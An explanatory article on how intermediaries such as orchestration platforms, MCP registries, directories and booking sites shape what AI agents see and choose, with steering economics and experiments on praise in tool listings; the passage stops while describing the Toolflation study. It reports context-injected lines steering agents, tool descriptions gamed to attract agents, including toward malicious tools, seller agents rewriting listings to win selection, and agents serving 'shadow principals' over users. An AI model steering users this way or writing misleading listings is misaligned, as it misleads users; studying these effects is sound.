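# Intermediaries that shape what AI agents see and choose, and whose interests they serve

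## What stands between an AI agent and the world

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a user's goal over several steps by calling outside services. It runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), the difference is that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent's user delegates a goal and the agent picks the actions. These can include booking travel, ordering groceries and managing money.

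An agent looking for a hotel room cannot visit the hotels, so it relies on what its model retained from training and on its context, which is all the text available to the model when it makes a choice. Much of that text comes through companies that are neither the user nor the hotel. These intermediaries decide which services the agent can call, which hotels a search returns and in what order. Their work is necessary because no agent could read every hotel listing in the world before answering. But they also have their own revenues and products, which can lead the agent to choose something other than what its user would want.

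### One request, from sentence to purchase

A user might connect Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to the travel site Booking.com and then type "book me a hotel in Lisbon under 200 euros."

Before that sentence reaches the model, an orchestration platform (the software that runs agents and sets their instructions, default tools and choice of model) combines it with other text. The platform adds the standing instructions of the operator (the company that deploys the model in a product, here Anthropic), any notes saved from earlier sessions, and descriptions of the available tools. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, observe that such software rebuilds this context at every turn, out of the user's sight, so a party that gets a line into it can shape every later answer. For example, the line "For travel, try our partner first"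 could steer the agent toward that partner whenever the user asks about travel.

A tool is an outside service the agent can call, such as a hotel search or a database. The most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024 and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now manages. The assistant's software sends the message `tools/list` to an MCP server, which returns a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema of the inputs the tool needs, such as city, dates and number of guests. When the model selects a tool, the software sends `tools/call` with the inputs filled in. The server returns the tool result, which the software adds to the model's context.

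The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them by itself, though the specification recommends that a human be able to refuse a call. The server owner supplies the tools' names and descriptions, so Booking.com, for example, in effect writes the text that Claude uses to judge whether Booking.com is useful.

Someone also had to make Booking.com available to the agent. A registry is a directory of tools or agents, usually with their providers' own descriptions. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official MCP registry checks that a publisher controls the account or web domain behind a server's name, stores the entry, and leaves ratings and curation to the marketplaces that copy its data. An app store also reviews what it lists and displays it to users. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps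 to ChatGPT* (2025) announced this arrangement for ChatGPT, whose apps also run on MCP. Developers submit apps, OpenAI reviews them, and users find them in a directory. Anthropic has a Connectors Directory, where the Lisbon user found Booking.com and pressed "Connect". At work, someone else may choose which apps are available. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that new enterprise workspaces start with a selected set of apps switched on, and that administrators can disable an app for everyone.

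An AI assistant can fail to use a tool even after the user has connected it. When Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) tried Booking.com, Expedia and Viator inside ChatGPT, the assistant at first replied that it could not use them, though the testers had connected all three. Each worked after more prompting. Claude used its travel connectors with little difficulty.

If the agent calls only Booking.com, it can fill the request only from that company's inventory. Qiu and Mei call this total foreclosure. A competitor demoted in web search results still appears lower on the page, but hotels behind a tool the agent never called do not appear at all. An agent can call two booking sites and compare them, but whether it does depends on the model, the operator's instructions and what the user has connected.

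Claude now sends its query. According to *About Booking.com Connector*, Booking.com's own guide, this consists of the destination, the dates (which Claude would first have to ask for), the number of guests and filters such as a price range. Booking.com returns a shortlist of up to ten places to stay. The search service and ranking steps that decide which listings or documents enter the context form the retrieval layer, and here Booking.com runs all of it. The chat history stays with Claude, which is good for privacy but means that Booking.com can't use details the query leaves out. Suppose the user mentioned earlier that the place must be quiet. The filters that Booking.com lists cover accommodation type, facilities, stars, meals, price and guest ratings, but not quietness. Claude can look for signs of a quiet street in the results it receives, but it can't consider a quiet hotel outside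 the shortlist unless it searches again.

If the user had not connected a travel tool, the agent might have searched the open web, and a different company would have run the retrieval layer. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) models this arrangement as a two-level market. Users choose among answer-writing systems, and those systems choose among search services that compete on quality, cost and the collections they can serve. The choice of search service is often made by a router, a component that directs each query to a service without the user's involvement.

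The information in each result comes from several parties. Booking.com explains in *How we work*, last updated in May 2025, that it relies on what properties tell it. Hotels set the prices. When an agent reads "four stars, 8.7, quality 4", the stars come from the hotel or an outside rating body, and Booking.com does not review them. The 8.7 comes from guest reviews, and the "quality rating" is a separate score that Booking.com calculates itself.

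The last step is payment. Booking.com's connector cannot take a booking inside Claude, so the user follows a link and completes the reservation on Booking.com, which warns users to confirm the price there because it can change. Taxes may also push a 195-euro room above 200 euros. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same handover for Radisson and Motel 6. According to *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (The Hotel Blueprint, 2026), OpenAI had left checkout to merchants in March 2026. A user who asks one of these products to book a hotel therefore still has to finish on a website, and can look around there before paying.

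In *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, Google announced hotel booking inside AI Mode, its conversational search, for users in the United States (Byers, 2026). A "Continue on Google" option appears beside ten partner companies, and the user pays through Google Pay. The hotel or booking site remains the merchant of record (the legal seller) and handles customer service.

### Who runs each layer and what pays for it

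Booking.com earns a commission from the property after the stay. Members of its Preferred Partner Program pay a higher commission, and the commission can influence where a property appears in the default order. Expedia also considers its own compensation when it ranks similar properties. The companies behind AI assistants differ in their approach to advertising. Qiu and Mei found in May 2026 that OpenAI was testing ads on its Free and Go plans while keeping its more expensive plans ad-free, that Google sold ads around its AI answers, and that Anthropic had committed to keeping ads out of Claude.

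| Layer | Who runs it | What it controls | How it earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and orchestration platform | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, or a company that builds on their models | Standing instructions, default tools, choice of model | Subscriptions and usage fees; at OpenAI and Google also ads |
| Registry | The MCP Registry and the marketplaces that copy it | Which tools software can find, and under what description | The official registry has backing from Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft |
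| App store | OpenAI, Anthropic | Which tools a user can connect | Mostly indirectly, by making the assistant more useful |
| Retrieval layer | Web search companies; booking sites for their own listings | Which results enter the context, and in what order | Ads; commissions |
| Marketplace | Booking.com, Expedia | Which sellers appear at all, and the form of a listing | Commissions, with higher rates or fees for visibility |
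| Checkout | The booking site or hotel, sometimes through Google | Final price, terms, payment | Commission or the room price |

One company can perform several of the functions in the table. In the Lisbon request, Booking.com owns the tool, ranks the results, hosts the listings and takes the booking. Google's AI Mode combines the assistant, the search and the payment screen. Such combinations save the user effort, but they also let one firm serve its own interests at several points in the same request.

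### Shortlist loss

An agent can fail its user without making any mistake, because the best option never reached it. Let A be the set of options available to the user, S the shortlist (the part of A that reaches the agent), and v(i) the value of option i to this user, after subtracting its price and any inconvenience. Then

**shortlist loss = max v(i) over A − max v(i) over S**

This is the value of the best available option minus the value of the best option shown. It is never negative, because S is part of A, and it is zero whenever the best available option is shown.

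Suppose a small guesthouse in Lisbon sells rooms only on its own website. A room there is worth 230 euros to the user and costs 150, a gain of 80. The best of the ten hotels Booking.com lists is worth 240 and costs 185, a gain of 55. Even a perfectly loyal agent that reads the ten results with perfect judgement leaves its user 25 euros worse off than necessary, which is the shortlist loss. If a careless agent picks a different hotel from the ten, with a gain of 40, the user loses another 15 euros, for a total loss of 40. Better judgement over the same ten results can reduce only the 15-euro loss, so the agent has to search beyond them to reduce the shortlist loss.

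The shortlist loss depends on which options count as available. Booking.com displays only properties that have a contract with it. The loss is 25 euros if the set A contains every room in Lisbon, but it may be zero if A contains only rooms on Booking.com, because that excludes the guesthouse. Both figures are valid, so anyone who reports a shortlist loss has to specify A. A loss also doesn't imply a commercial motive, since a limit of ten results or an availability record a few hours out of date can produce one.

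### Commercial influence

To capture motive, or at least the effect of acting on one, Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

**P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)**

- *x* is the thing that someone wants to promote, for instance one particular hotel.
- *P* is the probability that the system recommends or selects x.
- *u* stands for the user's preferences.
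- *c* stands for the situation: the conversation, the query, the circumstances. It has to mean the situation before the intermediary has done its work, since the intervention may change what the model later reads.
- *π* (pi) is the commercial intervention, such as moving a hotel up the results in return for a higher commission. The sign *∅* means no intervention.
- *do( )* is notation from causal inference. It marks a condition that someone sets, as opposed to one that an observer happens to find.

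The last item matters most. Hotels that pay for visibility may also have better photographs and more motivated managers, so agents might book them more often even if they didn't pay. A comparison of paying and non-paying hotels would attribute those extra bookings to the payment. The formula instead compares the same hotel, user and request with and without the intervention.

Influence can enter at any step of the chain. Qiu and Mei break down the probability that an agent picks option x by stage. In simplified form, it is the chance that the agent calls a given tool, times the chance that the tool returns x, times the chance that the agent then picks x, added up over all tools. Suppose a hotel sells only through Booking.com. The agent calls Booking.com in 80% of cases, the hotel makes the shortlist in 25% of those, and the agent picks it half the time it sees it. The hotel's overall chance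 of being picked is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%. If the hotel then pays for visibility and makes the shortlist 50% of the time, its overall chance doubles to 20% without any change to the model. The commercial influence is the difference of ten percentage points.

The untouched baseline, ∅, is hard to define for a search service, which has to put hotels in some order. Deleting commission from Booking.com's formula may not fully remove its influence. The rest of the formula relies heavily on clicks and past bookings, and hotels presumably got some of those because commission had already moved them up the page. Qiu and Mei list defining a neutral baseline among the open problems in detecting slanted framing.

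Commercial influence and harm to the user are also different things. If the hotel that paid is the best one for this user, commercial influence is above zero but the shortlist loss is zero. A search service that drops options at random causes a loss without any commercial influence.

### Three causes behind the same result

Suppose an auditor finds that agents now book a certain Lisbon hotel twice as often as before, and has ruled out a price cut or a new version of the model. Qiu and Mei distinguish three causes that could each explain the increase.

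The hotel may have paid for promotion. In paid promotion, an outside party gives the intermediary money for a better chance of being selected. This includes buying a marked advertising slot and paying a higher commission that counts in the ranking.

The intermediary may instead have favoured its own business without any outside payment, which is called self-preferencing. Booking.com owns no hotels, so it has less incentive to do this than a company that sells its own products in its own shop. In AI Mode, Google would be self-preferencing if it ranked hotels higher because their bookings run through Google Pay. There is no evidence that Google does this, and PhocusWire quotes Byers as saying that AI Mode also lists ways to book with partners outside the direct-booking scheme.

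Finally, the seller can manipulate the agent without the intermediary's help. The hotel rewrites its listing or plants pages on the web to make a language model more likely to choose it. Booking.com may know nothing about this and earns no extra fee. Such manipulation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary salesmanship. Adding "rooms face a quiet courtyard" to a listing helps both the agent and the user if it is true, but not if it is false.

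Booking figures alone cannot show whether payment, self-preferencing or manipulation influenced an agent's choices. Payment should leave a contract or an invoice, self-preferencing should leave a ranking rule inside the company, and manipulation should leave text that outsiders can read. The distinction matters because, as Qiu and Mei argue, the causes call for different responses: disclosure for paid promotion, competition law for self-preferencing, and platform security for manipulation. Users cannot easily identify the cause themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's agent, which can recommend Amazon's goods and also buy from other shops. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its choices.

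## When it pays an intermediary to steer

Suppose the agent looking for a room in Lisbon relies on a single booking site, where two hotels fit the request. A room at hotel A is worth 200 euros to the user and costs 120, which leaves a surplus of 80. A room at hotel B is worth 210 euros and costs 160, which leaves 50. Hotel A pays the site a 12% commission, or 14.40 euros. Hotel B pays 25%, or 40 euros.

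If the site steers the agent to hotel B, the user loses 30 euros and the site gains 25.60. The other 4.40 euros go to neither of them. This leaves out the hotels' profits, which depend on what each room costs to provide. In a 2015 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Kathryn Judge treats this kind of lost value as a bigger problem than the transfer of wealth from clients to intermediaries. In the hotel example, the transfer is larger, and the user bears both.

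The site also has to consider what happens if the user finds out. Say the user would then book elsewhere for good, which would cost the site 400 euros in future profit. If p is the chance of discovery, and the site keeps hotel B's commission either way, steering pays as long as

**25.60 > p × 400**

which means as long as p is below 6.4%. The threshold moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Gain from steering | Loss if the user finds out | Steering pays if the chance of discovery is |
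|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.60 | 400 | below 6.4% |
| Hotel B pays only 20 | 5.60 | 400 | below 1.4% |
| Hotel A also pays 40 | 0 | 400 | (it never pays) |
| The user is worth 2,000 in future profit | 25.60 | 2,000 | below 1.3% |
| The user is worth 100 | 25.60 | 100 | below 25.6% |
| The user has nowhere better to go | 25.60 | 20 | anything, even 100% |

The last row matters most for competition. Discovery does not restrain the site unless the user can also leave for one that steers less.

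Fear of losing users deters crude steering more than slight steering. Suppose hotel C offers the user a surplus of 78 euros and pays the site a commission of 20. Steering the agent from A to C costs the user 2 euros and earns the site 5.60. Few users would notice a loss of 2 euros, and fewer would leave over it, but the site can do this on every booking.

A site also sets ranking rules for all its users at once. A rule that steers 100,000 bookings from A to B earns 2.56 million euros. If individual users hardly ever notice, the main risk is that a journalist or regulator exposes the rule. With a 10% chance of exposure, the rule loses money on average only if exposure would cost the site more than 25.6 million euros.

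### What sellers' payments do to advice

The example takes the commissions as given, but sellers choose them, and they compete. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who recommends one of two products to a customer who cannot tell which is more suitable. The adviser privately estimates the probability that product A is the better match. The two sellers pay commissions f(A) and f(B). The adviser also values a suitable sale more than an unsuitable one, by an amount w, which can represent a fine, lost future business or professional conscience. The adviser recommends A when the probability that A is the better match reaches

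**cut-off = 1/2 − (f(A) − f(B)) / 2w**

With equal commissions, the cut-off is 50% and the customer gets honest advice. With the two hotels' commissions and a w of 400, the cut-off is 53.2%, so the adviser recommends B only when B is more likely to be the better match or A is only slightly more likely to be. At that cut-off, choosing B raises the chance of a bad match by 6.4 percentage points, the same figure as before. With a w of 40, the cut-off rises to 82%. If w is 25.60 or less, the adviser always recommends B.

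The formula depends only on the difference between the commissions. Inderst and Ottaviani show that if the two sellers have equal costs, they end up paying equal commissions, so the advice is unbiased however little the adviser cares about suitability. High commissions are therefore not proof of bad advice. The result assumes that customers understand the adviser's incentives and would not buy without advice.

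A seller with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so it wins more recommendations. Up to a point this is efficient, because its product takes fewer resources to make. Forcing the adviser to disclose commissions shifts recommendations away from this seller. Customers who see a high commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, which discourages commissions in general and the low-cost seller's most of all. Disclosure therefore improves matters when the adviser cares little about suitability, because the low-cost seller then gets too many recommendations. When the adviser cares a great deal, the low-cost seller already gets too few, and disclosure makes this worse.

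"Efficient" here refers to total value, regardless of the customer's share. Sellers in this model set prices equal to the customer's entire expected benefit, so the customer gains nothing when the outcome becomes more efficient. This makes the model a poor guide to how much a hotel guest would lose, though it is still a good guide to when commissions distort advice.

### Whether losing users is a real threat

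Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, examine how many users an intermediary will give up to earn more from the rest. Each user in their model prefers one of two stores but does not know which is which. The intermediary does know and decides how often to send users to their preferred store first. A user sent first to the other store shops there before going on to the preferred one. The detour earns the intermediary a second payment, but some users expect it and do not use the intermediary.

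Suppose 100 users each visit stores until they find the one they prefer. The preferred store pays the intermediary 14.40 per visitor, and the other store pays 40. If the intermediary sends everyone straight to the preferred store, it earns 1,440. If it sends half of them to the other store first, those users visit both stores, and it earns an average of 34.40 per user. Steering is more profitable unless more than 58 of the 100 users avoid the intermediary.

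How many users stay away depends on how much they mind an extra search. If that reluctance is evenly spread across users, Hagiu and Jullien find that the intermediary always sends users to their preferred store first when that store pays more, but its directions are no better than random when the less preferred store pays more.

This assumes that users know how reliable the directions are. If they didn't, the intermediary could always gain by making the directions slightly worse, and users who understood this would have no reason to follow the directions. An honest intermediary therefore benefits from letting users see how reliable its directions are.

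Charging users directly reduces the intermediary's incentive to steer, because it then has more to lose. If the Lisbon user also paid the site 20 euros a month and would cancel a year early after discovering the steering, the loss would rise from 400 to 640 euros and the break-even chance of discovery would fall from 6.4% to 4%. Hagiu and Jullien find, under their assumptions about search costs, that access fees make diversion less likely but do not generally eliminate it.

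The effect of competition depends on what the intermediaries compete for. Hagiu and Jullien sketch two extremes. If both intermediaries carry every store and each user picks one intermediary, the two compete for users and neither diverts them. If each store signs up with only one intermediary and users consult both, the two compete for stores and may divert users even more than a monopolist would. Their later paper, *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (2013), found that when platforms charge users fixed access fees, competition leaves diversion at the monopoly level. So a rival assistant or booking site does not guarantee better recommendations.

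### When favouring a seller helps the user

Paid prominence can benefit users if the highest-quality seller buys it. *Prominence and consumer search*, by Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, models a market in which every buyer looks at one prominent seller first. If sellers do not differ systematically in quality, the prominent seller charges less than its rivals, but buyers as a group typically end up worse off. If quality does differ, the highest-quality seller has the most to gain from prominence, and buyers benefit when it is the prominent one.

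That reasoning fails when the highest payment comes from a high price rather than high quality. In *Paying for prominence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011), sellers pay commissions to a salesman, who promotes the product with the highest commission and steers uninformed buyers to the more expensive product. Hotel B fits this pattern because it costs more, pays the intermediary more and gives the user less.

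Self-preferencing can also help or harm buyers. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) studies an intermediary that owns one of two sellers and sends it some uninformed buyers who would be better off with the other. In the model, the overall effect on buyers depends on how the sellers compete.

If sellers compete mainly on price, a better deal for the buyer means a lower margin for the seller. De Cornière and Taylor call this "conflict". A seller favoured by the intermediary has a guaranteed stream of customers, so it has less reason to cut its price. Its offer gets worse just as more buyers are steered to it, which always leaves buyers worse off.

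If sellers compete mainly on quality, as free websites funded by advertising do, a seller with a better product can also earn more per user. De Cornière and Taylor call this congruence. The extra traffic gives the favoured seller a reason to invest in quality, and buyers can end up better off. In the versions of the model where they calculate the effect on buyers, this happens only if improving quality is cheap enough and a poor match does buyers little harm.

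Hotel rooms for next weekend are closer to conflict, because a hotel can change its price by then but not its building. In this model, a duty to give unbiased advice would help the Lisbon user but could hurt users of a free map service. Requiring the intermediary to split uninformed buyers equally between the two sellers makes buyers worse off in both cases, because the sellers stop competing for customers they will get anyway.

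### Flights and prescriptions

Airline reservation systems are the classic case of self-preferencing. From the late 1970s, many US travel agents searched for flights through Sabre, owned by American Airlines, or Apollo, owned by United Airlines. Each system listed its owner's flights ahead of competitors'. Travel agents made most of their bookings from the first screen, so airlines listed lower down lost passengers. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for creating Sabre.

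In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, prohibited airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. Owners could still choose criteria that suited their own schedules, as long as they applied them equally to every airline.

The Department of Transportation let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and the ban on biased displays that July. By then US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and the internet gave them other ways to reach passengers. The sales removed the motive for self-preferencing, but an independent system can still sell a good position. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, the intermediary sells its recommendation to one seller after a break-up and always favours that seller. Buyers are still better off than under common ownership if the sellers compete on price, because the favoured seller must hand over part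 of its margin, which gives it less reason to keep that margin high. In 2016 the department adopted a new rule against undisclosed bias in flight displays.

Practice Fusion is a case of paid promotion. The company gave doctors free software for keeping patient records and earned money from drug companies. In 2016 the opioid maker Purdue Pharma paid it nearly $1 million to add a prompt about treating pain, which doctors saw during patient visits. According to the US Department of Justice, drug companies that paid for such prompts could help select the medical guidelines they were based on, set the conditions under which they appeared and in some cases write the text. The pain prompt ran until 2019.

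In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases, which also covered payments from other drug companies and false statements about its software. The criminal fines and forfeiture came to more than $26 million. By the arithmetic of the hotel example, a $26 million penalty for a $1 million deal should deter any company that puts its chance of discovery above about 4%, but Practice Fusion still took the money. Its users were trained professionals who read the prompt and could reject the advice, but they could not see from the prompt who had paid for it.

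### Agents that compare tirelessly

Human travellers tend to give up after a page or two of results, whereas an agent can read every listing it receives with almost no effort. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect capable agents to resist nudges and advertising that carries no real information. (One of the five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.) If they are right, agents would make steering much less profitable.

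Hagiu and Jullien's model supports part of this claim. Users with very low search costs visit both stores anyway, so the intermediary gains nothing by sending them to the wrong one first. But in the model in *Can Prominence Matter even in an Almost Frictionless Market?* (Rhodes, 2011), a prominent retailer earns significantly more than its competitors even though buyers' search costs are almost zero. These buyers know what they want but not which retailer sells it. An agent that opens web pages one at a time might have the same problem, but an agent that receives complete listings does not.

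Shahidi and colleagues also say their prediction holds only if the agent can consider all available options with complete information. If the booking site shows both hotels A and B, a tireless agent picks A regardless of their order, and the steering fails. The site can respond by leaving A out. The agent then carefully compares everything it has received and books B. The user's 30-euro loss is now a shortlist loss, which the agent cannot recover by comparing options better.

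*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) makes this objection more generally. Agents can find better deals and switch between platforms only if they have the relevant information, and whoever supplies an agent's data can be selective. The paper also warns of "shadow principals", meaning developers, platforms or advertisers whose goals an agent serves alongside its user's. Shahidi and colleagues themselves see this risk in a shopping platform's own agents, which may favour the platform's products or not consider what other platforms sell. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* (LaMontagne) points out that most users will find such an agent helpful without realising that its choices were limited from the start.

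Delegation can therefore make steering harder to notice. Someone scrolling through a booking site might come across hotel A, but someone who receives only a recommendation for hotel B sees a decent room at a fair price and has nothing to compare it with. If delegation reduces the chance of discovery from 10% to 2%, the expected cost of steering falls from 40 euros to 8. Steering then earns the site 17.60 euros per booking instead of losing it 14.40.

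Agents don't tire of repeating searches, so they could also push the chance of discovery back up by repeating one request in ten on a competing site or on hotels' own websites. If every such check revealed that hotel A was missing, and the user then left, the chance of discovery would be 10% and steering would no longer pay. Real checks would detect steering less often, because a competing site may leave out the same hotel and a hotel can be missing for innocent reasons. The company behind the assistant would also have to want to detect steering. If it receives a share of the booking commission, it would be paying for checks that reduce its own income.

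## Tool registries: how a listing becomes a tool call

A booking site can steer an agent only if the agent calls it, and an agent can call only tools whose listings it has received. Suppose a small Portuguese company runs a guesthouse search service that includes the Lisbon guesthouse missing from Booking.com. By calling this service, the user's agent could avoid the 25-euro loss caused by the shortlist in the earlier example.

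The company starts by writing a name and a description for its tool. An agent sees both, along with the tool's inputs, when it decides which tool to call. Glama's *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)* (2026) slightly overstates the description's role when it says that the agent reads nothing else. Glama, which runs a directory of MCP servers, cites an analysis of 856 tools in which 97% of descriptions had at least one defect and 56% did not clearly state what the tool does.

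The company then submits its listing to the official MCP Registry. Marketplaces copy the entry and decide where to display it. A developer or user finds it there and connects the tool to an assistant.

When the user asks for a room, the assistant's software may cut the connected tools down to a shortlist. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between a long list, which makes it harder for the model to choose, and a short one, which may omit the right tool. The Agentic AI Foundation says selection gets worse at about 20 tools. The search that builds the shortlist usually compares the request with the tools' descriptions, so the company's description of its tool affects both whether the model sees the tool and whether the model picks it.

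### What registries check and what they sell

The official MCP Registry confirms that a company controls the web domain behind its server's name and limits the length of free-text fields. It leaves security scanning to others.

The MCP Registry does not check whether servers' descriptions are accurate. Its *Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work at all. Spam includes a server whose description is full of marketing copy and has nothing to do with what the server does. The maintainers do not remove low-quality servers or servers with security vulnerabilities. The registry's *Terms of Service* prohibit listings intended to mislead, but the maintainers have little capacity to look for them.

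The registry's working group lists choosing between servers as out of scope (Model Context Protocol). Model Context Protocol (2025) called the entries "self-reported information" in its launch announcement.

Glama goes further by monitoring how servers behave, such as whether they write files outside their own directory. It sends servers it suspects are malicious to internal review, which can lead to delisting, and shows lesser risks on the public listing. It also scores each tool's definition from 1 to 5 on six criteria, giving the most weight to clarity of purpose. A server's definition score is 60% the average of its tools' scores and 40% the lowest one, so a server whose tools average 4.5 but whose worst tool scores 2 gets 3.5. Glama says definitions make up 70% of the overall quality score and the server's coherence makes up the rest.

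Arcade's *How We Score Every MCP Server* describes a similar grading system. For servers with public code, half the grade depends on the quality of the definitions. For remote servers, it depends on protocol compliance, security checks and support. Neither Glama's score nor Arcade's measures how often a tool's output matches its description, so a clear and complete description could score well even if it is false.

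Sellers partly control other signals. Glama tells server owners in its *Server Quality Checklist* that a complete profile "improves this server's visibility in search results". It also tracks usage as a sign of a server's value, and suggests that owners try their own server in the browser "to seed initial usage".

Several smaller directories sell visibility directly. The offers below come from MCPBundles' *Publishing & visibility*, MCP Servers' *Submit Your MCP Server*, AI Toolhouse's *Get Your MCP In Front of the Right Audience* and Agent Skills Hub's *Sponsor SKU*. Agent Skills Hub lists skills, which are packaged instructions for agents.

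| Directory | Offer, in its own words | Price |
|---|---|---|
| MCPBundles | "a branded public page you control" | $49 a month |
| MCPBundles | Banner: "First thing visitors see when they open the directory" | $129 a month |
| MCP Servers | "Faster review approval" and an "Official badge" | $39 once |
| AI Toolhouse | "featured at the top with a bold 'Featured MCP' tag" | $80 for seven days |
| Agent Skills Hub | From "Category placement" to "homepage spotlight" | $299 to $1,590 a month |

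Most of these offers target people. An agent that queries a directory through software never sees a banner, but the banner can still affect it, because a developer who connects the advertised tool may never look for a better one. The "Official badge" is more troubling because a visitor could take it as proof of who runs the server. MCP Servers lists the badge among the benefits of a $39 fee.

AllMCPs, another directory, has an MCP server through which an agent can search the directory, compare servers and order a paid "boost" for one of them. According to its Glama listing, the boost tool returns a payment link and an invoice. AllMCPs describes its list of alternatives to a given server as "ranked by fit and evidence that they work". It does not state in the boost tool's description whether payment changes the order of the search results that agents receive.

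### Praise and position

A seller can also influence agents for free by editing its tool's description. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that some edits made two models use a tool more than ten times as often. Later research on deliberate attacks showed that text optimised to attract agents can lead them to malicious tools. Ordinary sales language is more common, and no registry rule prevents a provider from calling its weather service "world-class".

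A separate project, *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), measured the effect of such language. Each trial gave a model one request and two tool listings, and the model had to call one of the tools. The listings differed in one respect, such as a phrase of praise, and every trial ran with the listings in both orders. There were four kinds of praise: superlatives, popularity among developers, endorsement by unnamed experts, and promises such as "Leave your users delighted". None of it contained checkable information. For comparison, some listings instead had a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast.

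The main studies used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. These are the changes in how often each model picked the edited tool, in percentage points:

| Change to the listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Superlative only | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity only | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement only | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome only | +6 | +4 |
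| Verifiable specification | +28 | +40 |
| First position instead of second, identical listings | +72 | +72 |

A specification gives the model a reason to choose a tool, but it was only about as effective at getting the tool chosen as a single superlative. When two listings were identical, the models picked the first about 86% of the time. This position effect is not universal. In an earlier experiment with more models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time.

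If two tools are equally good, praise only moves business from one provider to the other. Praise hurts the user when the praised tool is worse, so Wang also tested tools that could not do the job. Neither model ever chose a praised tool that didn't support the necessary region or language. For example, neither called a praised US-only weather service for a forecast in Nairobi.

The results were different for numerical limits. When a tool's limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's picks of that tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request involving a 300 MB file, where one tool had a 5 MB limit and the other a 2 GB limit. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. For an email to 120 recipients, with limits of 3 and 500, nano chose the praised tool with the lower limit only 20% of the time. Comparing limits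 may be harder when the units differ, though six applications are too few to establish this.

Wang then removed the sales text and presented the same limits as structured fields, each with a label and a value. Nano's correct picks rose from 49% to 88%. Most of this gain came from removing the sales text, because nano could usually compare the numbers in ordinary prose without it, picking correctly 84% of the time. Mini improved from 89% to 100%, entirely because the sales text was removed.

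A "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, but by only 3 in DeepSeek-V3. Even with the label, four of the five models chose the promoted tool more than half the time. Warning the models in their instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude's picks, by 12 points.

Some of these results are stronger than others. Wang preregistered the praise and format studies, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, although the record is in Wang's own repository. The plan included comparing structured fields with praised prose. Wang later separated numeric from regional limits in the praise study and added the comparison with unpraised prose. The label and warning results, and all the results for Claude, come from an earlier exploratory study whose topics Wang had chosen because they showed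 large effects. On three topics held back for a final test, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect.

The first version of *Agent-Facing Information Design in LLM Tool Registries* (Wang, 2026) claimed that praise accounted for 100% of the effect of optimising a description, that disclosure "fails structurally", and that standardised listings worked for every model. The revised results don't support claims this general. Labels had a large effect on most models, and the structured format alone had no effect on mini.

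The experiments also show why providers would use praise even if they would all be better off without it. Suppose two equally good weather tools share 1,000 calls a month. With the effect Wang measured for nano, if only one provider praises its tool, that provider gets about 960 calls. If both do, each gets 500 again, but both have paid for copywriting. Neither can stop alone without dropping to about 40 calls. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a registry could end it by removing the praise from what agents read.

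### When agents write the listings

In *Toolflation* (October 2026), Tang, Bai and colleagues had AI agents write the sales copy for tools, which a researcher had written in Wang's experiments, and measured what happened to the buyers. They used real tools, so their results show when a misleading description leaves the user without an answer.

Tang and colleagues took ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from the Apify store, a marketplace for such tools. For each platform, they combined 30 products or accounts with 12 fields, such as price or follower count, to make 360 questions. They ran every tool on every product or account beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four tools could answer none. A buyer that chose at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one that chose a working tool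 whenever one existed would succeed 98%.

Each tool then got a seller agent, which saw the vendor's original description, one real output record from its own tool, all the competing descriptions and how many times buyers had chosen each tool. The seller was instructed to get its tool selected more often, but was neither encouraged to exaggerate nor told to be honest. Sellers could rewrite their descriptions in each of 19 rounds. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions, in a new random order for every question. Prices were equal. There were 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two buyers and two platforms.

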